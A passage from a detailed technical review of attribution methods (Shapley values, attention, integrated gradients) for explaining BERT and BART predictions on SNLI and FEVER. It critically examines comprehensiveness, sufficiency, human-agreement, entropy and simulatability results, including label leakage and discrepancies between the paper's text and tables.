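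For token pairs and span pairs, Shapley values and attention again did best. The token pairs from integrated gradients were mostly worse than random pairs. This method scores token pairs by the effect of removing attention rather than words, so the pairs may identify something that masking words does not test.

The attention pairs for BERT do well even though they come from last-layer weights between words, which have no influence on the label. This suggests that these weights resemble earlier-layer weights that do influence it, or at least that they pick out the same words. The test masks "crowd" and "lonely" together, so it cannot show whether the model connected them. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their framework flattens pairs into sets of tokens. To check for a connection, one would have to mask each word separately as well as both together, and see whether the joint effect differs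 from the sum of the separate effects.

Token explanations were the most comprehensive in seven of the 12 comparisons between the forms of explanation, and token pairs were in the other five. Span pairs were never the most comprehensive, probably because they include words such as "a" and "of" that rarely change a prediction.

Span pairs always beat random ones in the experiments of Sun and colleagues, whereas Ray Choudhury and colleagues found random phrases much more comprehensive than attention-based spans. The earlier study, by Ray Choudhury and colleagues, measured the fall in probability, while Sun and colleagues measured changes of label. Ray Choudhury and colleagues also matched their random phrases to the number and length of the human annotations, while Sun and colleagues matched theirs to the average size of the explanations. Either difference could explain the conflicting results,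 so it would be unwise to treat either result as settled.

### Keeping only the highlighted words

The sufficiency test masks everything except the highlighted tokens. Sun and colleagues report that span pairs did best in seven of the 12 comparisons and token explanations in three, leaving two for token pairs. The attribution methods had no clear ranking, and the best one varied with the model and dataset.

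The paper contradicts itself about whether a higher score is better. The formula gives an explanation 1 point when the model keeps its original prediction and 0 when it does not, so a higher score should be better. According to the chart captions, however, lower is better. The appendix describes the score as an average of prediction changes, which matches the captions. Sun repeats the formula unchanged in her thesis.

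Most likely, the charts show how often the prediction changed and the formula is wrong. Ray Choudhury and colleagues' earlier measure also treats lower sufficiency scores as better. If the charts follow the formula and the team read low values as good, span pairs would be the worst form in those seven comparisons instead of the best.

Sun and colleagues attribute the success of span pairs to the fact that an unbroken phrase carries more meaning than scattered words. Another possible explanation is that phrases look more like the model's training text. "A crowd of people" among mask tokens is closer to normal English than "crowd", "up" and "man" with gaps between them, so the model may behave more normally on it whether or not the phrase was important. The FEVER results fit this explanation, because span pairs there had trouble beating random span pairs. Token explanations beat random tokens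 throughout, so their choice of words mattered.

The test is also easier to pass for some labels than for others. If a model predicted neutral whenever most of the text was masked, any explanation of a neutral prediction would appear sufficient, even a random one, while an explanation of a contradiction would have to move the model away from neutral. Averaging scores over all labels would hide this difference, as well as the more general problem that heavily masked pairs are unfamiliar inputs.

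### Overlap with human annotations

Sun and colleagues measure a method's agreement with human annotators by *average precision*. For each token that the annotators marked, they compute the share of marked tokens among those the method ranks at or above it, then average these shares. If the annotators marked "crowd" and "lonely", and a method ranks "lonely" first, "a" second and "crowd" third, the shares are 1 and 2/3 and the average precision is 0.83.

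These are the results for token explanations, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model and dataset | Shapley values | Attention | Integrated gradients | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 75.5 | 77.6 | 70.7 | 76.3 |
| BERT, FEVER | 58.1 | 56.9 | 61.1 | 63.1 |
| BART, SNLI | 65.7 | 73.7 | 70.4 | 73.3 |
| BART, FEVER | 59.4 | 52.2 | 57.6 | 60.9 |

Ten of the 12 scores are lower than the random baseline. The other two are the scores for attention on SNLI, which are above the baseline by 1.3 points for BERT and 0.4 points for BART. The paper gives one value for each combination of method, model and dataset, with no margin of error, so differences this small may be due to chance.

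The baselines are high because the annotators marked many of the tokens. A random ranking scores roughly the share of tokens that are marked, so a baseline of 76 suggests that about three quarters were marked. This leaves little room to do better than chance, but it does not explain why so many scores are worse. Noise in a method would move its score towards the random baseline, not below it. Attention scores 52.2 for BART on FEVER, where random tokens score 60.9, so it must favour unmarked tokens fairly consistently.

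Sun and colleagues note that explanations sometimes emphasise prepositions. The overlap score cannot show whether this emphasis comes from the models or from the attribution methods.

Token pairs and span pairs do better when one extracts and ranks their tokens. Token pairs then beat their random baselines in eight of the 12 cases and span pairs in seven, compared with two for token explanations. But part of their advantage over token explanations comes from their form. For BERT on FEVER, Shapley span pairs score 67.0, while Shapley tokens score 58.1. Random span pairs score 67.5, so choosing phrases at random is enough to get the whole improvement in this case.

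Comparing the forms of explanation is safer on FEVER, where all the human highlights come from SpanEx, than on SNLI. For SNLI, e-SNLI provides a separate set of word highlights, and the description doesn't make entirely clear which set the team used to judge the token explanations.

A stricter version of the test requires a method to find the right pairs as well as the right words.

| Model, dataset and form | Shapley values | Attention | Integrated gradients | Random |
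|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI, span pairs | 30.2 | 57.4 | 39.4 | 33.8 |
| BERT, SNLI, token pairs | 29.0 | 37.0 | 35.1 | 23.4 |
| BERT, FEVER, span pairs | 19.9 | 28.1 | 27.5 | 19.3 |
| BERT, FEVER, token pairs | 4.0 | 10.3 | 21.3 | 10.2 |
| BART, SNLI, span pairs | 37.4 | 47.3 | 34.2 | 28.3 |
| BART, SNLI, token pairs | 32.4 | 35.2 | 33.1 | 13.8 |
| BART, FEVER, span pairs | 22.9 | 20.7 | 18.7 | 16.8 |
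| BART, FEVER, token pairs | 4.7 | 2.6 | 10.5 | 8.6 |

Sun and colleagues write that Shapley values do worst on this test. That is true in all four rows for BERT but in only one of the four for BART, where Shapley values do best for span pairs on FEVER.

They also point out that even the best score here, 57.4, is far below the 78.3 that the same span pairs get when scored only on words, not on how they are paired. They conclude that finding the right pairs remains difficult. Comparison with random spans suggests a more favourable reading, because attention's spans are only 1.3 points better at finding words but 23.6 points better at finding pairs. Most of attention's advantage here therefore comes from matching phrases between the two texts.

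Yet this best score comes from the BERT weights that cannot affect the label, so weights can resemble human reasoning and still be irrelevant to the prediction. They may score well because many of the human annotations connect identical words. Automatic exact matches make up 62% of the short-span connections in SpanEx on SNLI and 86% on FEVER. An attention head that links each word to its copy in the other text would score well if those matches count as correct answers, but Sun and colleagues do not say whether they do.

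They see a trade-off between comprehensiveness and human agreement, since span pairs overlap more with the annotations but are less comprehensive. In her thesis, Sun treats this tension as a continuing problem for explanation methods. The evidence for a general trade-off is fairly weak. Among the token explanations for BERT on SNLI, attention scores highest on both measures. Span pairs also agree more with the annotations partly because they are phrases, an advantage that random phrases share.

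### How concentrated the scores are

Sun and colleagues measure the complexity of an explanation with entropy. They divide each score's absolute value by the total to get a share $p_i$, and compute

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

The entropy ranges from 0, when one entry has the entire score, to $\ln n$, when all $n$ entries have equal scores. The table shows the results for token explanations and the entropy of random scores between 0 and 1.

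| Model and dataset | Shapley values | Attention | Integrated gradients | Random scores | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 2.08 | 1.64 | 1.91 | 2.19 | 2.62 |
| BERT, FEVER | 2.76 | 2.22 | 2.57 | 2.98 | 3.18 |
| BART, SNLI | 1.86 | 1.95 | 1.94 | 2.36 | 2.76 |
| BART, FEVER | 2.82 | 3.07 | 3.19 | 3.13 | 3.38 |

An entropy of 1.64 corresponds to about five equal scores, and 2.08 to eight. Attention scores are the most concentrated for BERT, and Shapley values are the most concentrated for BART. Integrated gradients for BART on FEVER are spread more evenly than random scores.

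Low entropy can result from the method rather than the model's reasoning. Attention weights pass through a softmax, which exaggerates the differences between raw scores. A head that puts 90% of its weight on the separator would have very low entropy but be uninformative. Sampling noise raises the entropy of Shapley values by giving small non-zero scores to tokens that should have none.

Token pairs look the most complicated, with higher entropy than random scores in eight of 12 cases. This probably has more to do with the length of the list than with the pairs themselves. Sun and colleagues cut each list to the number of span pairs for that input. A maximum entropy of 2.62 for BERT on SNLI implies about 14 entries. For the race-car pair, the top 14 tokens would be two thirds of all 21 and include many low scores, but the top 14 token pairs would be the highest-scoring of 104. Scores at the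 top of a long list tend to be close together, which makes their entropy high. If all 104 scores were random numbers between 0 and 1, the top 14 would mostly be above 0.87.

### What disagreement between methods shows

The best method for token explanations depends on the model, the dataset and the measure. Attention scores best for BERT on comprehensiveness and concentration, while Shapley values score best for BART on both measures. Integrated gradients score best in only one case, agreement with humans for BERT on FEVER.

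Results on other tasks do not settle the ranking either. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) compared eight attribution methods on a model that classifies film reviews. SHAP agreed best with human highlights and integrated gradients had the most concentrated scores, while DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activations with those for a reference input, was the most faithful overall. On SNLI and FEVER, by contrast, the Shapley token explanations agreed with the annotators less than random tokens did in all four cases. The studies are not directly comparable, because *EvalxNLP* did not include attention and its faithfulness tests perturb tokens partially instead of removing them. Still, a method's success on single texts is a poor guide to its success on pairs of texts.

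Evaluation measures, like the explanation methods themselves, often disagree, according to Ray Choudhury and colleagues, who cite a 2020 comparison of explanation techniques for text classification by Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues. In Ray Choudhury and colleagues' own work on SpanEx, comprehensiveness and sufficiency disagreed strongly about the importance of the human-annotated relations in 4% of cases and moderately in another 13%. That is reasonably good agreement, but it may not hold for the rankings that attribution methods produce.

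*Order in the Court* found that the rankings of different attribution methods mostly don't agree. Two explanations can differ completely and both be right, so this doesn't necessarily mean that most of the methods are wrong. Suppose a model predicts contradiction for the race-car pair if it detects either the clash between "crowd" and "lonely" or the one between "starts" and "driving". If one method lists the first two words and another lists the other two, both are right in the sense that either pair is sufficient for the prediction. Both explanations would fail the comprehensiveness test, because the model can still detect the other clash when one is masked.

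Methods can also disagree because they measure different effects, as exact Shapley values and exact integrated gradients did in the two-word example. Neither contained an error, but the Shapley values are more relevant to someone who wants to know what happens when a word is removed, because integrated gradients depend on the model's behaviour partway between the word and a mask token.

A method is sometimes wrong, and anyone who knows how the model works can prove it. In the fact-verification model that labels every claim containing "not" as refuted and ignores the evidence, exact Shapley values and exact integrated gradients would both be zero for the evidence words, because those words have no effect on the output. An evidence word could still have a large attention weight, because the weight does not measure the word's effect on the label. Reading that weight as importance would be a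 mistake, even if several other methods also ranked the word highly.

Agreement between methods is weak evidence that they are right. If Shapley values and integrated gradients both use a mask token to represent a missing word, and the model handles masks oddly, both can be distorted in the same direction. With BERT and BART, nobody knows in advance which words the model used, so a more useful check is to take a word on which two methods disagree and replace it with several plausible alternatives. If "starts" ranks high in one list and low in the other, and the model still predicts contradiction with every replacement verb, the prediction does not depend on "starts" despite its high rank, though the word may still be one of several sufficient reasons for the prediction.

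## How simulatability is measured

In a simulatability test, an observer studies the explanations and predicts the model's outputs. The experimenter only has to count the correct predictions, so no one needs to know which words the model really used. The first observers were people, but most later work uses a *simulator*, a second model that learns to predict the first model's outputs.

### Tests with people

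In 2017 Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed two tests of this kind. In *forward simulation*, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person also sees the output and predicts how the model would respond to a changed input. Hase and Bansal (2020) pointed out in *Evaluating Explainable AI* that forward simulation is trivial for many methods. LIME, for example, fits a linear model to the outputs for many altered versions of an input. It reports the predicted probability along with its word scores, so a participant can read the answer from the explanation.

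Hase and Bansal therefore kept the explained examples apart from the test questions:

1. Participants study 16 examples with the correct labels and the model's predictions.
2. They predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They study the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. They predict the outputs for the same new inputs again, still without seeing explanations for them.

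The improvement from step 2 to step 4 is the estimated effect of the explanations, although seeing the examples a second time could also raise scores. The model was wrong on half of the test inputs, so participants who always gave the correct label would score only 50%.

The participants were 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics. They predicted the outputs of one model that classified film reviews and another that guessed people's income from a table of facts about them. None of the five explanation methods was among the three that Sun and colleagues compared. The closest was LIME, which, like Kernel SHAP, fits a linear model to altered inputs. With both types of test combined, LIME raised participants' accuracy by 11.3 points (±8.8) on the income data but by only 1.0 point (±9.6) on film reviews. Across all methods and groupings of the data, only two of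 20 changes were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict whether they would answer correctly.

One of the counterfactual questions shows how word scores can fail to help an observer predict a model's output. The model classified a review as positive, but changing "bittersweet" to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid" made the prediction negative. LIME had given all three original words weights below 0.04, compared with a constant of 0.91, so an observer would not guess from those numbers that replacing the words would change the prediction.

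Other studies with people have produced conflicting results. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes a 2018 experiment in which highlighted image regions did not help people predict the answers of a visual question-answering model. It also describes a 2020 study by Treviso and Martins in which people predicted a text model's output from the explanation alone, and explanations based on attention and on erasing words did help. Participants in the 2020 study saw an explanation of the same output they had to predict, a design that Hase and Bansal avoided.

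### Explanations as teaching material

Sixteen examples is a small number for learning how a model behaves. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) replaced the participants with simulators, which can train on thousands. They compare the explained model to a teacher and the simulator to a student. The simulator sees explanations only during training and gets the plain text in the test, so the explanations can help only if it learned something from them that applies to new inputs.

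Pruthi and colleagues tried two ways of using the highlights to train the simulator. One pushes the simulator's attention weights towards the highlighted tokens. The other gives it a second task of predicting which tokens the explanation would highlight. They explained a BERT classifier of film reviews, and each explanation was the 10% of tokens with the highest scores. They compared seven attribution methods, including attention and integrated gradients but not Shapley values. The table gives the percentage of outputs that the simulators predicted correctly, with the number of training examples in brackets.

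| Highlights in training | BERT, guided attention (2,000) | BERT, second task (8,000) | Recurrent network, second task (4,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6 | 94.9 | 71.1 |
| Random | 92.4 | 94.5 | 75.8 |
| Label code | 88.3 | 93.8 | 77.4 |
| LIME | 92.6 | 95.0 | 77.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 93.6 | 95.2 | 78.8 |
| Attention | 95.2 | 96.6 | 78.1 |

The label code highlights the first 10% of tokens if the prediction is positive and the next 10% if it is negative. Attention ranked first for both the BERT-base simulator and a larger BERT, and integrated gradients usually came next. Pruthi and colleagues point out that attention also helped the recurrent network in the last column, which has no attention layer. This addresses the concern that guiding the simulator's attention could favour attention-based explanations.

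The recurrent network in that column improved with every kind of highlight, by 4.7 points with random ones and by 6.3 with the label code. The second task itself probably helped a small network to learn, whatever the highlights showed. The benefit of integrated gradients is 7.7 points over a simulator without explanations but only 3.0 over one with random highlights, so a simulator without explanations is not a sufficient control.

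The rankings of methods were fairly stable. Kendall's τ between them averaged 0.52 over all pairings of simulator and training method, and 0.95 when only settings such as the learning rate changed. The rankings agreed less with the faithfulness tests, with an average τ of 0.39. LIME had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency of all the methods but was among the least useful for training simulators. Attention and integrated gradients, the two most useful methods for BERT, shared only 24% of their highlighted tokens, against the 10% expected by chance, so two explanations can highlight quite different tokens and both be useful to an observer.

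### Learning to explain

If a simulator's success measures the quality of an explanation, one can also adjust the explanation until the simulator succeeds. Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, did this for attention. Like Cohen-Wang and colleagues' AT2, their method learns a coefficient for every attention head, but from a simulator's mistakes instead of the effects of removing text:

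1. Update the simulator so that it predicts the explained model's outputs better and its own attention-based explanation moves closer to the explanation it receives.
2. Measure how well the updated simulator predicts other outputs without explanations.
3. Change the head coefficients in the direction that would have made step 2 go better, and repeat.

The loss in step 1 is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}$, where the first term measures wrong predictions, the second measures the gap between the two explanations, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. The explained model never changes. Another function sets many head coefficients to exactly zero, leaving a small group of active heads.

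The table shows the median result across five simulators. The film-review columns give the percentage of correct predictions. The last column gives the correlation between the simulator's ratings and those of a model that reads a sentence and its translation and rates the translation.

| Explanations in training | Film reviews (500) | Film reviews (2,000) | Translation ratings (4,200) |
|---|---|---|---|
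| None | 81.7 | 84.8 | 0.772 |
| Size of the gradient | 81.7 | 84.8 | 0.854 |
| Integrated gradients | 83.0 | 84.2 | 0.709 |
| Attention, average of all layers | 83.0 | 90.1 | 0.819 |
| Attention, average of last layer | 80.9 | 91.5 | 0.772 |
| Attention, learned coefficients | 91.5 | 92.8 | 0.863 |

Learned attention did best in all three columns. With 500 film reviews, it scored nearly seven points higher than the next-best method, which multiplies each input by its gradient and is not in the table. The translation task is the closest of the three to natural-language inference, because the model has to compare two texts. On that task, the simulator did worse with integrated gradients than with no explanation, and last-layer attention, which Sun and colleagues use, made no difference. Neither result is encouraging for explanations of sentence-pair models. However, the set-up puts integrated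 gradients at a disadvantage, because the simulator always has to reproduce the explanation with its own attention weights, which is easier if the explanation came from attention.

### The procedure of Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein

Sun and colleagues borrow from these studies but change the test. For each combination of model, dataset and explanation method, they proceed as follows:

1. Run the explained model on instances from the test set and record the labels it predicts, $y'$. These become the correct answers for the simulator.
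2. Divide these instances again into training, development and test portions.
3. Take the top span pair for each instance and count its tokens. The token and token-pair explanations may use the same number.
4. Insert the explanation into the text $x$, which gives a marked text $x_E$.
5. Train a simulator $S_E$, with the same architecture as the explained model, to predict $y'$ from $x_E$.
6. Train a control simulator $S_0$ on the same instances, but with the plain text $x$.
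7. Test both on the held-out portion, again with marked text for $S_E$ and plain text for $S_0$.

The simulatability gain is the difference between their F1 scores:

$$\text{gain}(E) = F_1\bigl(S_E(x_E),\, y'\bigr) - F_1\bigl(S_0(x),\, y'\bigr)$$

The control simulator scores 84.7 for BERT on SNLI, so a simulator that scores 87.9 with explanations gains 3.2 points. The other controls score 80.0 for BERT on FEVER, 79.9 for BART on SNLI and 73.4 for BART on FEVER.

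Step 7 is the crucial difference from Pruthi and colleagues, whose simulators never see an explanation in the test. Pruthi and colleagues test whether explanations of past predictions help simulators with future ones, while Sun and colleagues test whether an explanation of one prediction helps an observer identify that prediction. Sun and colleagues' test suits a reader who has a particular claim and its highlights on the screen, but observers can more easily succeed at it for the wrong reasons.

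Unlike Hase and Bansal, Sun and colleagues do not describe balancing correct and incorrect model predictions. BERT's F1 on SNLI is 88.4, so an observer who always gave the correct label, regardless of how BERT behaves, would predict its outputs with an F1 of roughly 88, which is already above the control. An explanation could therefore raise the simulator's score by helping it with natural-language inference in general, for instance by highlighting "crowd" and "lonely", without providing any information about BERT. Scoring the simulator separately on the instances that BERT gets wrong would show how much of the gain comes from this general help.

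The test is also fairly small. Sun and colleagues explained no more than 4,000 test instances per dataset and do not give the sizes of the three portions. If the held-out portion were a tenth of the total, it would have about 400 pairs, and each wrong answer would lower accuracy by a quarter of a percentage point. Sun and colleagues report one score per simulator, whereas Fernandes and colleagues trained five and reported the spread.

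### Two ways of showing an explanation to a simulator

Step 4 has two versions. The first puts angle brackets around the highlighted words in the text, with a mark after each to show its rank. The second leaves the text unchanged and adds a ranked list at the end. Sun and colleagues describe both without an example, so the plain numerals below are one possible form of the marks. Suppose the top span pair for the race-car pair is ("a crowd", "lonely road"). It has four words, so the other explanations get four words as well.

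| Form | Brackets and rank marks in the text | List added at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Token explanation | `A black race car <starts> 4 up in front of a <crowd> 2 of people. A man is <driving> 3 down a <lonely> 1 road.` | `lonely; crowd; driving; starts` |
| Token-pair explanation | `A black race car <starts> 2 up in front of a <crowd> 1 of people. A man is <driving> 2 down a <lonely> 1 road.` | `crowd, lonely; starts, driving` |
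| Span-pair explanation | `A black race car starts up in front of <a crowd> 1 of people. A man is driving down a <lonely road> 1.` | `a crowd, lonely road` |

In the bracketed version, only a shared rank shows that words belong to the same pair. In the list, commas join the members of a pair and semicolons separate entries. The list repeats words from the text and makes the input longer, so Sun and colleagues use the brackets for their main results. They acknowledge that the choice of format affects the scores.

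The three forms are not equally informative, even though they contain the same number of words. The token explanation above ranks four words, while the span-pair explanation has only one entry and therefore no ranking.

### When the highlights give away the label

In *label encoding*, the choice or order of highlighted tokens reveals the predicted label without showing why the model predicted it. For example, an attribution method might highlight the final full stop whenever the model predicts neutral, the first word for entailment and the second word for contradiction. A simulator would learn this pattern from a few training examples and predict every label correctly. For BERT on SNLI, its gain would be 15.3 points, the largest possible, even though the full stop played no part in the neutral predictions.

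Fernandes and colleagues report that when Treviso and Martins trained an explainer to maximise simulatability, it sometimes signalled the label by selecting only punctuation or uninformative words. Treviso and Martins' simulators received the explanation during the test, as simulators do in Sun and colleagues' procedure.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, tried to correct for the problem in explanations written as ordinary sentences. They count an explanation as leaking if a simulator can predict the model's output from the explanation alone, without the input. By this standard, about 97% of the human-written explanations in e-SNLI leak. They do not consider leaking a fault in itself, since a good reason often makes the conclusion obvious. Their score is the average of two gains, one for the leaking explanations and one for the rest:

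$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\text{gain}_{\text{leaking}} + \text{gain}_{\text{not leaking}}\bigr)$$

For example, suppose 90 of 100 predictions have leaking explanations. In that group, explanations raise the number the simulator predicts correctly from 60 to 90, a gain of 33.3 points. In the other group, they lower it from 6 to 5, a loss of 10 points. The ordinary gain is 29 points, but the adjusted score is only 11.7. In one real case, the simulator predicted 93.7% of the outputs using a model's explanations for SNLI, but the adjusted score was −15.8.

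Pruthi and colleagues doubt that averaging solves the problem of leakage. The averaged score is undefined if every explanation leaks the label, and it can be high even if all but one do. They instead withhold explanations at test time, which deals more directly with leakage through the full stop. A simulator that has learned to read the label code gains nothing from it once the brackets are removed, and in the first column of their results, the code lowered BERT's result by 4.3 points.

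Sun and colleagues reply in a footnote that leakage concerns explanations in natural language, and that theirs contain no information beyond the input. They are right that brackets around "crowd" and "lonely" add no new words, unlike a sentence such as "the road cannot be lonely if there is a crowd", which gives the simulator a new statement. But the positions of the brackets are new information, because they come from a calculation on the explained model that the control simulator has no access to. The toy method also highlights only parts of the input, yet it reveals every label, because three distinguishable patterns are enough to do so.

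A better defence is that Shapley values, attention weights and integrated gradients are not trained with a simulator, so they are not optimised to produce a code. This makes a perfect code very unlikely, but a partial one could still arise by accident. The attention scores come from one selected head, and under the classifier-weight method the predicted label influences which head is selected. If the head chosen for neutral predictions tends to attend to punctuation and the head chosen for contradictions does not, a highlighted full stop will signal "neutral", much as in the toy case. The number of highlighted words could also signal the label if the top span pairs for one label are usually longer.

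The line between a code and a reason is hard to draw exactly. If BERT predicts contradiction because of the word "not", an accurate explanation will highlight "not", and a simulator will learn to associate that highlight with contradiction. This is acceptable because the association would also help with new pairs, and masking "not" would change BERT's prediction, whereas masking the full stop would not. An explanation with a large simulatability gain but poor comprehensiveness therefore deserves some suspicion, although redundant reasons can produce the same combination.

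Two further controls would narrow the possibilities. The first is a simulator that sees only the positions of the brackets, with every word masked. If it predicted the labels well, the positions alone would be encoding information about them. The second is a simulator given random highlights, which Sun and colleagues use as a comparison for their other measures but do not report for simulatability. Pruthi and colleagues' results with a recurrent network show that even random highlights can improve a simulator.

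### Simulators as stand-ins for people

Sun and colleagues justify using simulators by stating that automated simulatability correlates strongly with human studies, citing Pruthi and colleagues. The cited paper doesn't support the claim. Pruthi and colleagues showed 30 crowd workers 60 film reviews each, 40 of them with highlights, and asked them to predict the model's output for the other 20. The model had misclassified half of the reviews. Workers who had studied LIME highlights were right 68% of the time, compared with 69% for attention highlights and 75% for random highlights. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the experiment neither confirms nor refutes the simulators' ranking. The paper does report a correlation of −0.72, but between the accuracy of machine simulators and the amount of noise added to human highlights.

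Better evidence comes from Hase and colleagues, though it concerns written explanations. Three of them did the simulator model's task themselves for 600 predictions on SNLI and a set of common-sense questions. They agreed with the simulator on whether an explanation leaked the output in 78% of cases, with a rank correlation of 0.53. On whether the explanation helped, the correlation was only 0.29. Explanations corrected the simulator's prediction in 159 cases, and corrected the human's in 50 of those. Often the human could already predict the output from the input alone.

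Label encoding could widen the gap for highlights. A simulator trained on thousands of marked texts can learn a weak correlation between punctuation and neutral predictions, which a person who has seen 16 or 40 examples would probably miss. People also bring their own ideas about what a text means. In the experiment by Hase and colleagues, humans were better at simulating humans and models were better at simulating models, by an average of 12.8 points. Sun and colleagues' simulators have exactly the same architecture as the model they predict, BERT, so their gains may not indicate how much a fact-checker would gain from the same highlights.

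## Which method helps a simulator most, and why

Shapley values helped the simulators most when the explanations consisted of single tokens. They raised the simulators' F1 by 4.7 points on average, while attention and integrated gradients each raised it by 2.2. For token pairs and span pairs, the best method depended on the explained model, the dataset or the format.

Sun and colleagues published 72 gains, one for each combination of method, form, model, dataset and insertion format. They did not average the gains, so the means below are calculated from their tables. "Brackets" refers to marks inside the text, and "list" refers to a ranked list at the end.

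### The gains for single tokens

| Model, dataset and format | Shapley values | Attention | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI, brackets | 2.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| BERT, SNLI, list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| BERT, FEVER, brackets | 3.9 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| BERT, FEVER, list | 5.7 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| BART, SNLI, brackets | 8.3 | 1.5 | 5.9 |
| BART, SNLI, list | 3.4 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| BART, FEVER, brackets | 6.7 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
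| BART, FEVER, list | 4.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Mean | 4.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Shapley values help the simulator most in six of the eight settings. Both exceptions are on SNLI with the list format. In all four FEVER settings, Shapley values rank first, attention second and integrated gradients third. On SNLI, the ranking changes with the format for both models.

The largest gain in the study was 8.3 points for BART on SNLI, which raised the simulator's F1 from 79.9 to 88.2. If F1 were the same as accuracy, this would remove about 41% of the control simulator's errors. The same explanations gained only 3.4 points when presented as a list. The words and their ranks were identical, so the display format changed the gain by 4.9 points, twice the average gap between Shapley values and the other methods.

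The average lead also depends heavily on two of the eight settings. Shapley values beat attention by 6.8 and 5.1 points for BART with brackets, and these two differences make up 61% of the total lead. In the other six settings, the lead averages 1.3 points.

Simulators of BART had more room to improve than simulators of BERT, because their controls scored lower. This may have helped Shapley values, but attention and integrated gradients gained at most 1.6 points each on FEVER, where the control for BART left 26.6 points to gain.

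### The gains for span pairs and token pairs

For span pairs, Shapley values again have the highest mean.

| Model, dataset and format | Shapley values | Attention | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI, brackets | 3.2 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| BERT, SNLI, list | 3.1 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| BERT, FEVER, brackets | 3.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| BERT, FEVER, list | 5.6 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| BART, SNLI, brackets | 7.9 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
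| BART, SNLI, list | 6.9 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| BART, FEVER, brackets | 7.2 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| BART, FEVER, list | 4.8 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Mean | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.1 |

The results behind this mean differ between BART and BERT. Shapley values lead in all four BART settings, averaging 6.7 points, compared with 4.3 for attention and 3.5 for integrated gradients. They lead in none of the BERT settings, where they average 3.9 points and integrated gradients average 4.7.

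Token pairs helped less.

| Model, dataset and format | Shapley values | Attention | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI, brackets | 1.9 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| BERT, SNLI, list | 1.8 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| BERT, FEVER, brackets | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| BERT, FEVER, list | 1.8 | 5.5 | 4.2 |
| BART, SNLI, brackets | 3.6 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| BART, SNLI, list | 1.3 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| BART, FEVER, brackets | 5.5 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
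| BART, FEVER, list | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.4 |

Attention has a slightly higher mean than the other two, but it is best in only three settings. Shapley values are also best in three, and integrated gradients in two.

Shapley values did worse with token pairs than with single tokens in every setting, and the rule for matching the number of tokens may be part of the reason. Suppose a model only adds up the effects of its words, which are 6 for "lonely", 2 for "driving" and 1 for each premise word. Bivariate Shapley gives each pair in such a model a quarter of the sum of its two words' effects, so "lonely" paired with any premise word scores 1.75 and "driving" paired with any premise word scores 0.75. If the explanation is limited to four distinct tokens, the highest-scoring pairs fill it with "lonely" and three premise words. This leaves out "driving", which would rank second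 in a list of single tokens.

For integrated gradients, single tokens did better than token pairs in all four SNLI settings but worse in all four FEVER settings. These differences could be due to the form of the explanation or to the change of method between single tokens and token pairs.

### Where the paper's text and its tables disagree

Sun and colleagues use the bracket format for their main results. They write that span pairs were the best form in nine of 12 cases, but their tables show ten. In the two exceptions, Shapley values for BERT on FEVER and for BART on SNLI, single tokens did slightly better.

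Counting both formats, integrated gradients is the best method for span pairs in three of the four BERT settings and none of the BART settings. With brackets, it is best only for BERT on SNLI. The text describes it as consistently the best, which is a more important discrepancy.

The sentence might instead mean that span pairs were consistently the best form when the scores came from integrated gradients. That is true in all four bracket settings, but it is also true for attention, even though Sun and colleagues say the other techniques show no clear trend. On either reading, the tables don't fully support the text, and they are the better guide for choosing a method.

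Span pairs improve simulation by up to 7.9 points, as the text also reports, but Shapley token explanations improve it by 8.3 points in the same setting.

The appendix claims that the list format consistently beats brackets for BERT, but it does so in only 11 of 18 comparisons, with an average advantage of 0.7 points. The opposite claim for BART is much better supported, since brackets won 17 of 18 comparisons, with an average advantage of 1.8 points.

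Span pairs are still the most useful form overall. Across both formats, they were best in 18 of 24 cases, with a mean gain of 4.5 points, compared with 3.0 for single tokens and 2.6 for token pairs. For BERT with the list format, however, they were best in only two of six cases.

### Whether context explains the success of span pairs

Sun and colleagues attribute the success of span pairs to context and coherence, as they did in the sufficiency test. The fairest test of this idea in their data compares span pairs with the token pairs that the clustering algorithm builds them from. The two forms have about the same number of distinct tokens, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of grouping. Span pairs produced larger gains in 22 of 24 cases, by an average of 1.8 points, which is fairly strong evidence that grouping tokens into phrases helps.

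Grouping also changes how the marked text looks. A span pair needs only two sets of brackets, whereas four separate words need four sets and four rank marks. BERT and BART were pre-trained on ordinary text, so frequent interruptions could make a sentence harder for them to process. This would not fully explain the advantage of span pairs, because they also led single tokens in the list format, which leaves the original sentences intact. Their lead was 1.6 points with brackets and 1.2 points with lists.

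A simulator might also benefit from any pair of phrases, whether or not the explained model used them. This is plausible because random spans matched the human annotations about as well as some carefully chosen ones.

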